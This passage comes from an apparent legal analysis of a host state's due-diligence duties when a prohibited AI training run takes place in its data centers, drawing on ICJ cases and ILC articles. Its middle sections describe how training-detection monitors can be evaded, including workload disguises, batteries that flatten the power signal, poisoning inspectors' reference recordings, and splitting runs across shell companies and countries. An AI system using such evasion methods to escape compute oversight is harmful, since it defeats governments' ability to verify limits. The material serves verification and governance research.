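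Direct proof, such as a minister's memo approving the run, would be rare, so the complaining state would usually have to rely on a combination of facts. For example, H's energy ministry might have approved a new power line for the site, customs records might show who imported the chips, and an official might have visited the data center in the first week. H's reaction could also suggest that it knew, for instance if it answered the letter with an angry protest about spying but never asked the operator whether the allegation was true. Albania reacted in a similar way when it complained about the minesweepers but ignored the mines.

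A court could also appoint experts, as it did for the Albanian coast. It might give them the reports and power readings that H had at the time and ask whether a competent regulator would have recognized the run. This would be fairer than asking people who already knew about the run, but it would work only if H had kept the records and was willing to produce them.

Even a long list of suspicious facts may not prove that H actually knew of the run. The Court gave indirect evidence special weight when it led "logically to a single conclusion". A new power line, a shipment of chips and an official visit are all consistent with an ordinary data center that serves thousands of customers. If the evidence fits that explanation as well as it fits a prohibited run, the claim that H actually knew should fail.

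Constructive knowledge would be easier to prove because it does not depend on what was in anyone's mind. The complaining state would have to show what information H had, or could easily have obtained, and what a reasonable government would have done with it. The evidence would largely be documents and expert opinion, though H would hold most of the documents.

The complaining state should also choose its accusation carefully, because it would need much stronger evidence to show that H secretly worked with the firm than to show that H ignored a warning. In both *Corfu Channel* and the genocide case, the Court rejected the more serious accusation and accepted the less serious one. Britain had a witness who claimed to have seen the mines, but it could not prove collusion. Bosnia failed to prove complicity because the evidence did not establish "beyond any doubt" that Belgrade was clearly aware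 of the genocide when it supplied its aid.

It also may not collect the evidence in any way it likes. Britain sent minesweepers into Albanian waters in November 1946 against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, arguing that it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but still relied on the mines found in the sweep as evidence.

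A government that broke into the data center's computers to copy its activity logs might similarly be responsible for the break-in, while a court used the logs against H. The break-in would be less clearly unlawful than the minesweeping was. Jensen noted that some lawyers, including a senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, do not regard sovereignty as an enforceable rule in itself. Jensen also thought that states had so far tolerated some operations on other countries' computers.

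An AI agreement could make proof easier by reversing the burden for hosts that are parties to it. Once another party had shown that a prohibited run took place in H, H would have to show that it had carried out the required checks and still had no reason to suspect the run. *Corfu Channel* does not prevent this, because the Court was applying general international law and states can agree on a different rule of evidence. The reversal would be fair if the agreement specified in advance which records hosts must keep. Otherwise, a government that had carried out the checks could lose its case because it had not recorded them.

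## What a host state can see and control in a data center

To decide what H should have known, a court needs evidence of what a competent government could have found out. Some signs of a large training run are visible from outside the building, but the company that operates the chips holds most of the useful evidence and can keep some of it from everyone.

### Signs from outside the building

If each of the 50,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. The grid operator has to approve a connection that large, a planning office has to approve the building, and the cooling system may need a water permit. Customs officers process the chips unless somebody smuggles them in. H therefore knows, often months before day 1, that it has a site large enough for prohibited training.

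These records do not show how the chips are used afterward. The same site could run only inference, which means using finished models to answer users' questions. An ordinary electricity meter, which might record a total every 15 minutes, is little help in distinguishing training from inference.

A faster meter can better distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow the training rhythm as it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings.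 The meter must take at least two readings a second, and H could clamp it to a supply cable without having to trust the operator.

A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested a stricter method that combines a whole day's recordings. The best disguise they had found, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. The day-long test caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

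The disguise also makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a small model, disguised training took 93% more compute to reach the same quality. If that held for a run as large as the one in H, the firm would need its chips for 174 days instead of 90. It would still cross the limit on day 58, so H would have more time to discover the run but no more time to prevent the breach.

No one has yet tested the method on a real data center. Other work with a regular cycle, including some kinds of bulk inference, can also trigger it. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and an operator may have an innocent reason to install them, since large swings in demand cause problems for the grid. H could respond by putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

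The meter's most serious limitation for a compute treaty is that it cannot measure the size of a training run. The agreement in the worked case allows any run below 10²⁶ operations, so a site that lawfully trained smaller models would set off the alarm all the time. Total energy use only weakly bounds the amount of computation if the operator is trying to mislead the verifier. The method would be most useful at a site whose operator had declared that it did no training.

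### What the provider can see

The provider, the company that rents out the chips, knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled harm between states, notes that providers can also keep records, monitor some uses and restrict access. It proposes that a state with a duty of diligence could fulfill it by regulating providers, but it does not argue that international law imposes a general duty of diligence on the companies themselves.

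*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes technical signs of a very large training run, such as the number of chips working together, steady use near their maximum speed, and distinctive traffic between them. A provider could measure some of this at its network switches. The use of more precise numbers than inference requires has also been proposed as a sign of training, but it is less reliable because developers have trained large models with low-precision numbers too, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Monitoring memory for changes to the model's weights might work better, since training changes them constantly, but the same paper estimated that this could take up to three years to develop.

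In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. The detector learned only the patterns of the declared work, which was inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. Kimpson compared this approach with two earlier studies from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, whose detectors learned to recognize training from examples.

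| Study | Where it measured | Result | Weakest result or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Supply to the whole site (simulated) | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% of five-minute recordings, or 87% of runs over a day |
| Kimpson | Power supply of one chip | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged, including five disguises | Can miss training if the operator corrupts the reference recordings |
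| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power supply of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection against one disguise, though a second test restored it to at least 98% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own sensors | 98% accuracy | 43% detection against one disguise |

Kimpson's method depends on inspectors recording examples of only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while they record, the detector may learn to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 short recordings of training to a reference set of 340 made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely. It also raised no false alarms on the declared work, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

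The experiment used one chip and a very small model, whereas H's site has 50,000 chips. Inspectors would also need access to the building and the operator's hardware. An agreement can grant that access, but a court should not assume that a government without one could have used the same tools.

### What neither of them easily sees

Even a provider that can tell a firm is training a model may not know what kind of model it is. The calculations for a customer-service model look much like those for a model that could help design weapons. Encryption can hide the data and code, and the firm can misstate its purpose. If H's duty depends on how dangerous a model is rather than on its size, the provider cannot tell from its measurements whether the duty applies.

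Total compute is also hard to establish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that one actor might be behind many apparently separate cloud customers, splitting the work among them in parallel or in sequence. H's records might reveal links between customers of data centers on its territory, but H has no such records for data centers abroad.

Suppose the firm trains in H for 45 days, copies the unfinished model to an equally large site in another country, and trains it there for another 45 days. Each country hosts about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit, but the total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ is above it. Each government could have perfect records of its own site and no evidence of a prohibited run. The second government could ask the firm how much training the model had already had, but it would need H's help to check the answer.

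### Rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia

Chinese companies already rent advanced chips in other countries, partly because the United States restricts the sale of such chips to China. The three cases below show how little a host government may know about the customer. No binding compute limit applied to them, and nothing suggests that any of them was a secret training run of the size in the worked case. The *Wall Street Journal* did most of the original reporting.

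In March 2025, four Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Kuala Lumpur with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. They rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, trained AI models there and went home with the results (The Diplomat, *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?*, 2025). If each server held eight chips of the speed assumed in the worked case, the group would have needed more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about 12 days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

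The customer was also hard to identify. Fudzilla reports that the developer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia tightened its audits, the Malaysian data center asked for a locally registered customer, and the developer set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian directors. An official who checked only the customer's registration would have seen a Malaysian firm.

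The Malaysian government knew of the general problem before the *Journal*'s story appeared. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the trade minister said that Washington wanted to make sure servers with Nvidia chips reached their intended destinations, and that he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules for data centers. In June, after the story, the government began checking whether it was true, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The trade ministry said, in a statement quoted in Newswav's *Miti verifying reports of Chinese firm using Nvidia, AI chips*, that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. It was checking for breaches of domestic law and offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods.

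A government bound by a compute limit would have reason to investigate after a press report like this, but the report would have come too late to stop the training because the engineers had already left.

A second Malaysian case is much larger. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use a planned cluster of 500 server racks with 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware put its value at about $2.5 billion. If each chip reached 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days. Aolani Cloud would formally own and operate the cluster, but it had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. According to The Decoder, Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and has leased other Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025.

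Nvidia considered the arrangement lawful because American rules allow companies to build and run clouds outside China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) criticized those rules for restricting where the chips go but not necessarily who uses them. In a 2025 statement, Malaysia had already left such deals to the companies. After the press coverage, its government could hardly claim to be unaware of the cluster, but the number of racks does not show what, if anything, ByteDance would train there.

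The Shanghai startup INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, Indonesia. Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered this legal. The telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the 32 server racks holding the chips for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer. Customs records would normally show a purchase of that size, and Indosat is large and well known, so Indonesian officials would have known whom to ask. But the records would not necessarily have shown who was renting the chips.

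### Foreign owners and confidential data

A foreign-owned data center is still subject to H's law. H can withhold a license, summon the local managers or order the grid operator to disconnect the site. Backup generators might keep the chips running for a while, but they are poorly suited to powering a 90-day run. H more often has trouble getting information, because local staff may look after only the power and cooling while an office abroad keeps the contracts and controls the software.

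Another government may then be able to get the records more easily than H. The US Cloud Act lets American officials obtain data held abroad. TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told American diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the act. If an American company ran the site, H might first learn of the training run from the US government.

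Confidentiality rules may also prevent a provider from looking at customers' data or giving it to the government. These rules would not excuse H from its obligations to other states, but they protect the site's other customers, so part of the solution may be technical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes methods that would let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing their code or data. For example, H could ask a customer to prove how many operations it ran and leave the rest private.

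### Data embassies

A government can also agree to give up some authority over a data center. In 2017, Estonia signed an agreement to keep copies of critical government data in Luxembourg, safe from an invasion or cyberattack at home. As Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) explains, the treaty gives the data center diplomatic status, which lets Estonia keep control of this "data embassy." Monaco set up its own in Luxembourg in 2021.

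Saudi Arabia has proposed a much broader version that would also be open to private companies. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted the public on a draft Global AI Hub Law from April 14 to May 14, 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes the draft's three types of hub, each a data center or a separate part of one. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* compares a private hub's privileges to those of a diplomatic mission.

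| Type of hub | Who uses it | What the foreign state receives | What Saudi Arabia would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, under a bilateral agreement | Immunities for staff and premises; protection for its data and communications | Secure the physical infrastructure |
| Extended | An operator, under an agreement with the foreign government | Its law governs the data, and it guarantees the operator's compliance | Depends on the agreement |
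| Virtual | A service provider and its customers | Exclusive jurisdiction over the customers' content | Act against content that could harm Saudi Arabia or "any other state" |

Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still described it as a draft in late August 2026. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018.

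If H had a law like the Saudi draft, the firm would probably use a virtual hub. It could choose to have D's law govern its content if it was incorporated or domiciled in D. According to Mondaq, D's authorities would then be responsible for overseeing the content, investigating it and enforcing the rules. If D had not joined the AI agreement, they might see nothing to investigate.

Under the draft, H could still act if it reasonably considered that processing the content could harm another state. That power fits the no-harm rule well but a compute limit less well, since a training run can exceed the limit without harming anyone. H could also end the arrangement to protect its national security, but the hub's legal protection would normally continue for another 120 days while customers moved their data, which is longer than the 90 days the whole training run takes.

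A private hub would be harder to deal with. H might have promised another government to keep officials out and the infrastructure working. Cutting off the power could then breach that promise, while leaving it on could breach the AI agreement. Negotiators could prevent this conflict by excluding very large training runs from the hub's protection. A government could still store a copy of its population register there, since that does not require 50,000 AI chips.

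### Pleading a lack of capacity

International law takes a state's limited means into account. The International Court of Justice addressed differences in capability in paragraphs 290 to 292 of its 2025 climate opinion, and the summary published by the United Nations calls a state's capabilities a "key factor" in determining the standard of diligence. But the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea warned in its 2024 climate opinion that states should not use limited means as an excuse for undue delay or inaction.

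The best precedent for a host that cannot control its territory is *Armed Activities*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2005. Uganda brought a counterclaim accusing the Congo, then called Zaire, of tolerating rebel groups that attacked Uganda from the mountains on the border. The area was more than 1,500 kilometers from the capital, and by Uganda's own account the central government had almost no presence there. The Court found that neither country had been in a position to stop the rebels, so it did not treat Zaire's inaction before May 1997 as toleration and rejected that part of the counterclaim.

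Judge Tomka disagreed, arguing that difficult terrain and the absence of government from part of a country do not remove the state's duty of vigilance there. The majority's approach seems fairer to a government that has lost control, but it offers little help to most data center hosts. Unlike rebels in remote mountains, a 70-megawatt data center needs a reliable grid, fast network connections and a steady supply of parts. If H could approve these, it will have difficulty proving that it had no authority over the site.

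A small host state might lack engineers who can recognize a training run, but it could still question the operator or accept another government's offer of experts. Once the facts are clear, it needs no special expertise to have the power disconnected. Lack of capacity is therefore a better defense for failing to detect the run than for failing to stop it.

H's position is weaker if it caused its own inability to supervise data centers. Under article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may plead *force majeure* when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation, but not if its own conduct caused the situation. A state chooses whether to sign a data embassy agreement and whether to approve new data centers faster than it can hire people to supervise them. According to The Diplomat, Malaysia approved them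 too fast in this way.

However, H might not need *force majeure*. If its duty is only to make reasonable efforts, it could argue that it did everything it could on day 20, when it no longer had the legal power to inspect the hub. The result would depend on when the court measured H's capacity. It would make more sense for the court to also consider H's earlier decision to give up that power, since otherwise H could reduce its duty to one group of states by signing an agreement with another. The *Alabama* tribunal similarly refused to let Britain rely on the weakness of its own laws, and the seabed chamber had the same concern about sponsors of convenience.

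A state can limit inspection without being careless. States have given up some authority over embassies and foreign military bases for good reasons, and a small backup center for government records creates little risk of prohibited training. The plea should fail if H could have foreseen the problem, for example if it granted immunity to a site with 50,000 chips after joining the AI agreement. If H signed the hub agreement first, it should at least have tried to renegotiate it before promising other states that it would prevent prohibited training.

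If a state never joined the AI agreement, it was not careless toward the parties in giving up powers it would have needed only to enforce the agreement's limit. It would still need some way to deal with a serious danger to its neighbors.

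## What the duty would require in law, inspection and reporting

A dispute over two pulp mills gives the most detailed guidance on what the law expects of a host that can control its data centers. Foreign companies planned to build the mills on the border between Uruguay and Argentina. Uruguay won on its supervision of the mills but lost on its failure to tell Argentina about them in time.

### The mills on the River Uruguay

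Under the 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay on the River Uruguay, a country planning works that could affect the river must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the works might significantly damage the other country. If the commission thinks they might, or cannot decide, the planning country must notify the other, which has 180 days to respond. If the other country objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate before they can go to court.

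The Spanish company ENCE and the Finnish company Oy Metsä-Botnia each set up Uruguayan subsidiaries to build a pulp mill near Fray Bentos. According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Uruguay gave ENCE's mill its initial environmental authorization in October 2003 and Botnia's in February 2005. ENCE gave up its site in 2006, and Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007.

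The commission had asked for ENCE's environmental assessment a year before the authorization. Uruguay sent the commission only a summary for the public, and nothing about Botnia's mill. Argentina received the full files after Uruguay had authorized both projects. Uruguay replied that the companies themselves had told the commission about their plans. The Court held that information from a company cannot replace the information the state owes. It also faulted Uruguay for allowing construction work before the negotiations had ended.

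Argentina's claim about pollution failed. The Court described the customary duty of prevention strictly, saying a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The treaty required Uruguay to monitor private operators as well as regulate them. Argentina thought the mill needed a third stage of wastewater treatment, which Uruguay said would use more energy and chemicals. The Court found no evidence that the mill fell short of the industry's best available techniques, and no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill had harmed the river. The duty therefore does not seem to require every technically possible precaution.

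The Court decided by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, and by 11 to 3 that it had not breached its duties to protect the river. Argentina had argued that breaching the procedural duties automatically meant breaching the duties to protect the river, but the Court held that a state must answer for each separately. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, because Uruguay could lawfully have gone ahead with it once the negotiation period was over.

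If the AI agreement required H to report very large training runs before licensing them, H could breach that duty even if the run stayed below the agreement's limit. A press release from the firm would not satisfy the duty. The agreement could let data center companies report directly to an international agency, but H could not adopt that arrangement on its own. If H has not joined the agreement, the Pulp Mills judgment is less useful to a complaining state, because the duties Uruguay breached in that case came from a 1975 treaty to which it was a party.

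### When a state must assess the risk

The Court also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity could do significant harm across a border. The state must ensure that the assessment takes place before the project starts, and must monitor the project's effects afterward. It can decide what the assessment should contain, as long as it takes proper care.

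In December 2015, the Court explained when this requirement applies, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and Costa Rica had built a road beside it. The Court held that a state must first find out whether its project carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the state that could be harmed, where that is necessary to decide on precautions.

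The dredging posed no such risk, so Nicaragua did not need a full assessment. Costa Rica's road did pose one, because of its scale and closeness to the river, so Costa Rica should have studied the effects before building began. It did so only afterward, and the Court rejected its argument that an emergency exempted it. But Nicaragua did not prove that the road had significantly harmed the river, so Costa Rica, like Uruguay, had broken a procedural duty without breaking the duty to prevent harm.

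If a court applied the same approach to AI, H could begin by asking how many chips the customer wanted, for how long and for what purpose. A modest order for weather forecasting would need no further study. If the customer wanted 50,000 chips to train a language model, H would need a safety review before it licensed the run.

McIntyre found the guidance in the 2010 and 2015 judgments not entirely consistent, and the 2015 sequence leaves a gap. The Court did not examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because it had already found that Costa Rica had not made the required assessment. A host that never makes an assessment may therefore never have to notify other states. It would be in breach for failing to assess, but other states would still not be told about the run.

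### From license to emergency warning

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) arranges similar duties in a longer sequence. Here is what most of them could mean for data centers:

| Articles | What the host must do | Possible measure for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | Take all appropriate measures, including laws and monitoring | A licensing law and a regulator whose inspectors can enter the site |
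| 6 | Authorize the activity beforehand, and again before a major change | A license for each order above a set size, and a new one if the customer adds chips or time |
| 7 | Base its decision on an assessment of the risk | A check of the customer's identity, the planned number of operations and any safety tests |
| 8 | Notify states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for a reply | Notice to treaty partners before the run starts |
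| 9 and 10 | Consult those states and seek a fair balance of interests | Talks about conditions, such as a cap on chip use or visits by foreign experts |
| 11 | Respond to a state that has received no notice but has good reason to worry | A reasoned answer to the letter of day 20, and a power to suspend the job |
| 12 | Exchange information during the activity, and afterward if a risk remains | Running totals from the provider, and a report on where the finished model went |
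| 16 and 17 | Plan for emergencies and warn other states at once | A contact point that is always open, and a rehearsed way to shut down the chips |

Article 6 fits data centers well because it covers changes that could make a harmless activity hazardous. A site licensed only to answer users' questions would therefore need a new license before it began training. The article also covers activities already under way when the state adopts the rules. H could let a training run already in progress continue while the firm applied for a license, but it could not exempt the run from needing one.

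A six-month waiting period is twice as long as the whole training run, and the steps in the river treaty could take 390 days. An AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines, or customers would have to apply long before they received their chips.

The articles also deal with lawful activities and give other states no veto. If consultations fail, the host may go ahead as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. But if H is party to an agreement that limits compute, it must refuse any run above 10²⁶ operations, however valuable the model might be, so consultations make sense only for smaller runs.

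A state also cannot safely assume that every article reflects custom. In the pulp mills case, Argentina cited article 13, on informing the public and hearing its views, to argue that Uruguay had to consult people living near the river. The Court found no such obligation in the texts Argentina cited, although Uruguay had consulted the residents anyway. A state complaining about H would do better to rely on the duty to assess a serious risk, which the Court has endorsed for environmental harm.

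A host outside the agreement might protect itself by voluntarily adopting similar measures. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice accepted that a state outside the climate treaties may meet its customary duties by cooperating in a way equivalent to a party, but it has the burden of showing that its policies are adequate. By analogy, H could point to its own licensing and reporting rules. The analogy would be weak if only a few countries had joined the AI agreement, since almost every country has joined the climate treaties.

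### Checks by the companies that rent out chips

H's regulator can rely on compute providers for some of this information. Governments already make banks identify their clients so that criminals cannot launder money anonymously. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a similar know-your-customer scheme for compute providers. *From Compute to Coercion*, which draws on their work, proposes that states require providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and, in some cases, suspend or restrict access.

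The proposal is meant to address a problem of timing. Domestic courts usually deal with harm only after it has happened, and international law often becomes usable only once an operation is serious enough and can be attributed to a state. The proposal mainly concerns influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance, but the same problem arises once a firm has taken a finished model away. Each provider's duties would depend on factors such as the likely harm, the provider's control over the equipment and its leverage over the customer. Leverage could be a problem in H, because a provider that earns most of its income from one tenant has little reason to report that tenant. H would therefore have to audit the provider's reports.

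H would first have to decide how large an order must be to require a license. If it licensed only orders that could exceed the limit on their own, the threshold would be about 12,900 chips for 90 days, assuming the chips ran at full speed. The firm could avoid needing a license by using its five shell companies, which rent 10,000 chips each. If H set the threshold at a tenth of the limit, any order for about 1,300 chips or more over the same period would need a license. All five shell companies would then have to apply, and the firm would need at least 39 companies to stay below the threshold. The lower threshold would also apply to many more lawful customers, so the check for smaller orders should be short.

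Checking a company's registration isn't enough, as the Chinese developer's locally registered company in Kuala Lumpur showed. The provider should also ask who owns the customer, who is paying, who will use the chips, and whether the model has already had any training elsewhere. H could then compare providers' answers to find orders that share an owner or bank account.

The provider should keep a running total for each customer and its affiliates, and report when the total reaches half the limit. In the worked case, this would happen on day 29, leaving H another 29 days to investigate before the run became illegal.

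H also needs the legal power to suspend a job before finishing its investigation. Training software normally saves its progress at intervals, so a lawful run could resume after a pause. But if each chip rents for $2 an hour, pausing a run on 50,000 chips would cost $2.4 million a day, so a fair law would require good evidence for a suspension and give the customer a quick appeal.

### Failing to report

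An AI agreement should treat a failure to report as a breach in itself. Suppose H discovers the run on day 40 and orders the provider to stop it, but doesn't report it. The run has not exceeded the limit, so H has prevented the prohibited training. But the firm may already have copied the unfinished model to a data center in another country, where exceeding the limit would take less than a third of the original computing. The other government can stop this only if somebody tells it that the model exists.

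H should report suspected prohibited training before it has full proof. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice accepted that the first report to the commission could come before a full assessment, provided that it contained enough information for a preliminary judgment. H could similarly send a short notice within a few days of finding serious grounds for suspicion, and add the details later. H should state in the notice that it has not confirmed the allegation, since a false report could damage a lawful business.

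Article 11 of the prevention articles offers a procedure for handling the letter of day 20. The state that writes it must have reasonable grounds and document them. H must then either begin the notification procedure or give reasons why it thinks it does not have to. If the other state is not satisfied, it can ask for prompt consultations. During the consultations, if the other state asks, H must take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. H would therefore have to respond to a well-documented letter, though it would not have to do what every foreign letter asks.

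*Whom must H tell?* Under an AI agreement, H would presumably have to notify the agency or group of states that the agreement names. H could not satisfy its duty by mentioning the run privately to an ally, just as Uruguay could not replace the river commission with a channel it preferred. Without an agreement, H would have to notify the states likely to be affected, which are hard to identify when anyone can copy the model. The International Law Commission suggested that states could share information through a competent international organization when an activity might affect many countries.

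H might also ask D for the firm's records. This is sensible if D's government knows nothing about the run, but if it ordered the run, the request would warn the firm. Before contacting D, H should make sure that the provider has preserved its logs.

If the unfinished model began attacking foreign computers, that would be an emergency, and article 17 would require H to warn the affected states without delay and by the fastest means available, much as Albania should have warned the approaching ships in *Corfu Channel*. A run that passes the limit without any sign of danger is not obviously an emergency, which is another reason for the agreement to set its own deadline.

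### Secrecy and national security

Article 14 lets a host withhold information vital to its national security or concerning industrial secrets or intellectual property. H could therefore withhold the firm's code, training data and methods. It would still have to cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible, including a general description of the risk and the harm that might follow.

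The exception refers to the security of the state where the activity takes place, so H could not rely on D's security interests. The commentary applies the exception to the ordinary duties to notify, exchange information and inform the public, and does not mention the duty to warn in an emergency. If the model were attacking a hospital abroad, H could not delay the warning to protect the firm's trade secrets.

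The firm might argue that the size of its training run is a secret, because competitors could use it to estimate how good the model will be. This argument should fail if H has joined the agreement, since nobody can apply a compute limit without knowing the run's size. The agreement could protect the firm by allowing only a few officials to see that figure. H would have a more serious problem if the run were part of its own secret defense program. The negotiators would have to decide in advance whether to exempt such runs.

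### Cost, privacy and poorer hosts

Inspection would cost little compared with a run of this size. At $2 per chip-hour, the firm would pay $216 million for its 90 days, while ten inspectors earning $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year. The International Law Commission expected the operator to pay for prevention and the state to pay for its own administration and monitoring. H could recover its share through license fees. The cost of inspection would be harder to justify for small orders, which is a good reason not to set the threshold much lower than a tenth of the limit.

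A high threshold also makes privacy easier to protect. Students, hospitals and small businesses rarely need 1,300 AI chips for three months, so H would not have to collect their names. The records of large customers are commercially valuable, and a government could misuse them to favor its own companies. H's law should therefore specify who may see the records and when providers must delete them.

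Poorer hosts are held to a somewhat lower standard, but the Commission expected every state to at least monitor hazardous activities. That minimum would include reading license applications and asking for running totals, but it might not include testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Articles 9 and 10 also let states negotiate how to share the burden. If other governments want more checks than H can reasonably afford, they can offer to pay for them. H can also point to those governments' own rules, since the Commission thought it might be unreasonable to hold the host to a much higher standard than the complaining state applies to itself. For example, a government that never inspects its own data centers would have a weak case for insisting that H inspect every rack.

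### Three hosts and the same run

Suppose three countries have joined an agreement that requires them to take appropriate measures and to report prohibited runs. The same firm could complete the same prohibited run in each country, and the three governments could still end up in very different legal positions.

The first host has no law on data centers and no regulator, so it is plainly in breach. Switzerland was in a similar position in 1986, when pollution from the chemical company Sandoz reached the Rhine. According to the Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. The first host may not have broken a duty to report training runs it discovers, because it discovered none. The agreement should therefore also require every party to collect reports from providers.

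The second host has copied an excellent law from another country but appointed nobody to enforce it. It should have known of the run because providers sent it reports, which nobody read. The pulp mills judgment is directly against this host, since adopting rules is only part of due diligence. The law may even make the case against the host easier to prove, because it shows that the government had the power to stop the run.

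The third host checked who owned each customer, compared the running totals and sent inspectors to the site. The firm deceived it with forged ownership papers and false records of what the chips were doing. This host has probably met its duty to take measures, but it must still report the run once it discovers the deception. It should also change its checks, because due diligence is a continuing duty. If another firm deceived the host with the same forgery a year later, the host would have a much weaker excuse.

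The third host would also need evidence of its own efforts. The Commission's commentary would place more of the burden of proof on the host than on the complaining state. The Court did not do this in the pulp mills case, which is better for H, but a careful government would not rely on the Court's approach and would keep dated records of every check it made.

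## Which states answer for a prohibited run, and with what consequences

H did not order the training run, but D's government may have, and the company that rents out the chips may come from a third country whose government could have stopped it. Other states may therefore have claims against several governments, and D's part in the run can affect whether a court may judge H.

### When the run is the directing state's own act

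The firm's conduct does not become D's merely because its managers work there. Four of the rules in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) could make it D's:

| Article | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The actor is an organ of the state | A laboratory in D's defense ministry places the order |
| 5 | The state's law gives a company public powers, and the company is using them | The firm runs border controls for D and trains the model as part of that work |
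| 8 | The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A minister in D tells the firm to train the model abroad |
| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | On day 60, D declares the run a state project and orders it to continue |

Article 8 is the most likely to matter, and control is the hardest part of it to prove. The International Court of Justice set the test for control in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The United States had helped to finance, organize, train and equip them, but the Court declined to treat their abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court applied the same test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case and rejected the looser "overall control" test that the criminal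 tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used.

A firm can therefore accept a good deal of help from D without its conduct being attributed to D. Subsidizing the firm, owning a third of its shares and promising to buy the finished model would not show that D controlled this particular run. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, owning a company is not enough unless the state uses its ownership to achieve the result in question. If the directors D had appointed voted to move the run to H to get around the limit, the case against D would be much stronger.

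The test is sensible for ordinary industrial policy, since governments support many companies whose daily business they do not run. But it is also easy to evade, because an official can tell the firm how much D would value such a model without ever giving an instruction.

Even if the run is D's act, it breaches the agreement only if D has joined. If the firm acted on its own, D may still have broken a promise to control its companies, depending on the wording. A promise not to permit prohibited training by anyone "within its jurisdiction", as in Scher and colleagues' draft, arguably covers a firm managed from D wherever its chips are, while a promise about D's territory does not cover training on chips elsewhere.

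### Help for another state's breach

H could also be responsible for helping D. Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) applies to a state that "aids or assists another State" in a wrongful act. The assisting state is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary international law in 2007.

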